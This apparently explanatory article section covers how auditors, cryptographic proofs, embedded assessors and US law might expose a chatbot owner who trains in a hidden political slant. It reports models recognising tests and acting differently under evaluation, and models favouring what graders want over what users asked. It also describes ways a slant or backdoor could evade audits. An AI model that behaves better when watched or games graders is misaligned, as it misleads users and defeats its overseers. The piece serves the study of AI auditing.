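Volkswagen's cheating came to light after researchers at West Virginia University put portable equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The closest equivalent for chatbots is to have real users ask the questions from their own accounts, as the Algorithms+Elections Project did before the midterms. An owner would struggle to give those users balanced answers without also giving balanced answers to the voters it wants to influence.

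### Are two services running the same model?

An auditor who suspects a switch can test whether a service is running the model it is supposed to run. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to a commercial service and to a trusted copy of the weights, then compared the two sets of answers. Their test uses a measure of similarity k, such as the number of positions at which two answers have the same character. With x and x′ for answers from the service, and y and y′ for answers from the trusted copy, it estimates

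MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E means the average over many pairs. Suppose two answers from the service match at 30 positions on average, two from the trusted copy at 32, and one from each at 25. The result is 30 + 32 − 50 = 12. If both were running the same model, it would be close to 0. The auditor then shuffles the answers, as in Kröger and Barkett's test, to check that the gap isn't chance.

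With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model about 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. The differences are unlikely to be political, because many companies compress models to save money, which also changes the answers.

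So comparing the service with a trusted copy can't settle whether the service is slanted, whatever the result. The two will match if the released weights are themselves slanted, or if the slant appears only for swing-state users and none of the prompts mentions a state. The public has no trusted copy of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, but outsiders could compare the answers given to a known auditor's account with those given to a volunteer's. If these differed on the minimum wage but not on jigsaw puzzles, the auditor would have a good reason to ask the owner why.

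### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently under test even if the owner hasn't arranged it. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. In one rather clumsy test of whether it would flatter a user's political views, the model wrote that it thought it was being tested, possibly on political topics.

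Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, lists this recognition in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) among the reasons testing only the finished model isn't enough. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises Apollo's earlier joint work with OpenAI, which found that awareness of being evaluated affects how models behave and that, as training by reward goes on, models can increasingly put what a grader seems to want ahead of what the user asked for.

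Political tests are especially easy for a model to recognise, because users with ordinary questions about wages don't present 62 statements to agree or disagree with, or ask for an essay on each side. A model that has learned to score well with graders might give its most balanced answers on these tests and still emphasise job losses when users ask about wages, in which case the audit would underestimate its slant. Auditors could avoid this by studying real conversations, as OpenAI did when it estimated political bias in ChatGPT's traffic, but only the owner has access to them.

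### What more access would add

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need deeper access to a system. An auditor who can only ask it questions has to find failures by trial and error and can't study its parts separately. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which inputs are most likely to produce a behaviour, examine the activations, and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. It suggests that auditors could work on the company's premises or through a restricted interface, so that the company needn't hand over its weights.

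Since October 2026 a few outsiders have had some of this access at two companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised similar access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower pilots with four organisations.

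| Assessor | Company | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions | Selected models, saved versions, relevant training data and some researchers |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by reward, and the monitoring of models | Saved versions and records from that run |
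| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Model internals |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and transcripts |

None of these published descriptions mentions ideological slant. Apollo's remit practically excludes it, because a slant the owner wants doesn't go against the developer's intentions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* comes closest, since it covers tests for deception and manipulation, but those tests measure the model's behavior rather than the company's aims.

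*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, which includes saved versions of models, source code, and training and evaluation data. This access would be well suited to finding a slant, because an auditor could compare versions from before and after each stage of training, search the training examples for answers about the minimum wage, and check the serving software for steering. But an assessor would also need permission to look for a slant, and the right expertise. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

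### What could the assessors publish?

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. According to Сизов, it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

The redaction terms were broader for a report that METR published three weeks after the announcement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a plausible concern for a report on how AI speeds up research. But an owner could give the same reason for redacting data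 filters and instructions to raters, which are the documents most likely to show that a slant was intentional.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. If an employee told an assessor on these terms that the company had hired raters for their political views, and the assessor had neither documents nor the company's confirmation, the public would learn only that the company had refused to confirm something.

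Transluce controls the text of its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and will report which requests for further access OpenAI refused. It says its access is not "employee-level".

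Critics think OpenAI's restrictions are too tight. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved. The restriction on messages would matter greatly in an audit for slant, because internal messages are among the few records that can show intent.

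### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can help auditors as well as owners. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way for a provider to prove that a particular model produced a particular response. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one exact set of weights without revealing them. It then attaches a mathematical proof to a response, which anyone can check against the commitment. If the provider has switched models, it can't produce a valid proof.

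The proofs are expensive. They take 70 to 95 times as much computing as the response itself, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. But an auditor wouldn't need a proof for every response. If the provider switched models in a share c of conversations and the auditor demanded proofs for m of them, chosen at random afterwards, the chance of catching at least one switch would be

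1 − (1 − c)ᵐ.

With c at 1% and 300 proofs, the chance is about 95%. Those proofs would use as much computing as 21,000 to 28,500 ordinary responses, which is very little for a large company. The auditor would have to choose which conversations to check after the provider had answered, because otherwise the provider could behave well only in those.

This would defeat an owner who showed auditors one model and voters another. If the proof covered the whole computation, it should also fail when the serving software added a steering vector that wasn't in the committed model. It would expose a hidden system prompt only if the owner had to reveal the full input. It would not reveal a slant in the committed weights, because our owner could commit to the slanted assistant and honestly prove that every answer about job losses came from it.

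To deal with that, the owner would have to prove how it trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss proofs that a developer ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data. An auditor could then examine the dataset, confident that the owner hadn't added 200 slanted answers later. Such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training, which already takes a lot. It must also cover the random numbers used in training, since the white-box backdoor can be planted by tampering with those alone. And it can't show that the agreed data was balanced. If the owner had already deleted articles reporting few job losses, the proof would still be valid for the data that was left.

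### Colleagues and records

Training a slant into a model usually involves more people than editing a prompt does. At xAI, one employee could change Grok's instructions. To fine-tune a commercial model, someone has to write or choose the examples and run the training, and others test the result before release. The company's systems keep the examples, the settings and the saved versions of the model, at least for a while. Investigators could use these records as evidence, along with testimony from the people involved.

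A slant is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. If, for illustration, each person who knows has a 5% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 14% with three people and about 64% with 20. Real colleagues are not independent, because they influence one another, and many would keep quiet out of loyalty or fear for their jobs.

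They also have to recognise the slant. Graham's economics answers looked measured and factually defensible, so a colleague who reviewed 200 of them might see nothing wrong. An owner could describe the job as improving the assistant's knowledge of labour markets, and most of the people involved would believe it. Automation may weaken this check further, because fewer people will know what went into a model if AI systems choose the examples and run the training. NPR reports that Anthropic is using AI to speed up its model development significantly.

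### What the law requires

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents.

The White House Office of Management and Budget implemented the order with a memorandum in December 2025. The office gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

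Our owner's assistant might well pass the truthfulness requirement, because every sentence about job losses could be true. The requirement asks models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. An intentional slant would break the neutrality requirement, but the reporting system probably wouldn't reveal it, because a federal employee who received one answer stressing job losses would see nothing worth reporting.

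Agencies can ask for more than the prompt. According to Executive Gov's description of the memorandum, they must request basic documents such as the acceptable use policy and a description of the model or its data. They may also ask what the vendor did during pretraining and later training, how it evaluated the model, and whether anyone else modified it. An agency that buys through a reseller may get less. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes the memorandum as saying that the information available then depends on the original developer's willingness to cooperate.

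The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has proposed a policy that would apply beyond government purchases. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), dated July 1, argues that a company could be deceiving consumers if it steers a model against their reasonable expectations. The proposal explicitly covers slants introduced through training. One of its examples, quoted in the law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, is a company "training a model surreptitiously to produce ideologically motivated distortions" in answers to factual questions. BCLP also notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and that the one real case concerned misleading claims about what a product could do.

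This approach has an advantage over the purchasing rules because it doesn't require proof of intent. Under the standard set out in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect how they use the product. The FTC can also compel companies to hand over internal documents during an investigation. But it would first need a reason to investigate, and the proposal doesn't require companies to undergo audits.

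A company could avoid the charge by being open about its aims. The disclosure would have to be prominent enough to correct any contrary impression from the company's marketing, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026) explains. An assistant that opposed a higher minimum wage would probably be acceptable if it told users so, but not if it was advertised as impartial.

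The proposal is itself political. It responds to an order from Trump about state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models, and the FTC singles out Colorado's AI law as one that appears to push companies towards the state's ideological objectives. In comments on the draft, which were due by July 31, civil liberties and technology groups objected on free speech grounds. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) complained that the FTC hadn't explained how the First Amendment would allow it to police such outputs. The digital rights group EFF (2026) called the proposal a viewpoint-based restraint on speech, said its disclaimers would amount to compelled speech, and suggested other transparency measures that courts would be more likely to uphold. Their concern is reasonable, since an agency that decides which answers are distorted could impose its own slant.

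Disclosing a vendor's prompts but not its weights or training would not reveal a trained slant. Our owner could hand over the real system prompt, and it would be neutral. Asking about later training would be more useful, but the vendor writes the answers. It could truthfully say that it had improved the assistant with expert-written material on labour economics, without revealing the slant. To learn more, an agency would need the training examples and the rule for choosing them, or an auditor allowed to compare the model with the version from before that training.
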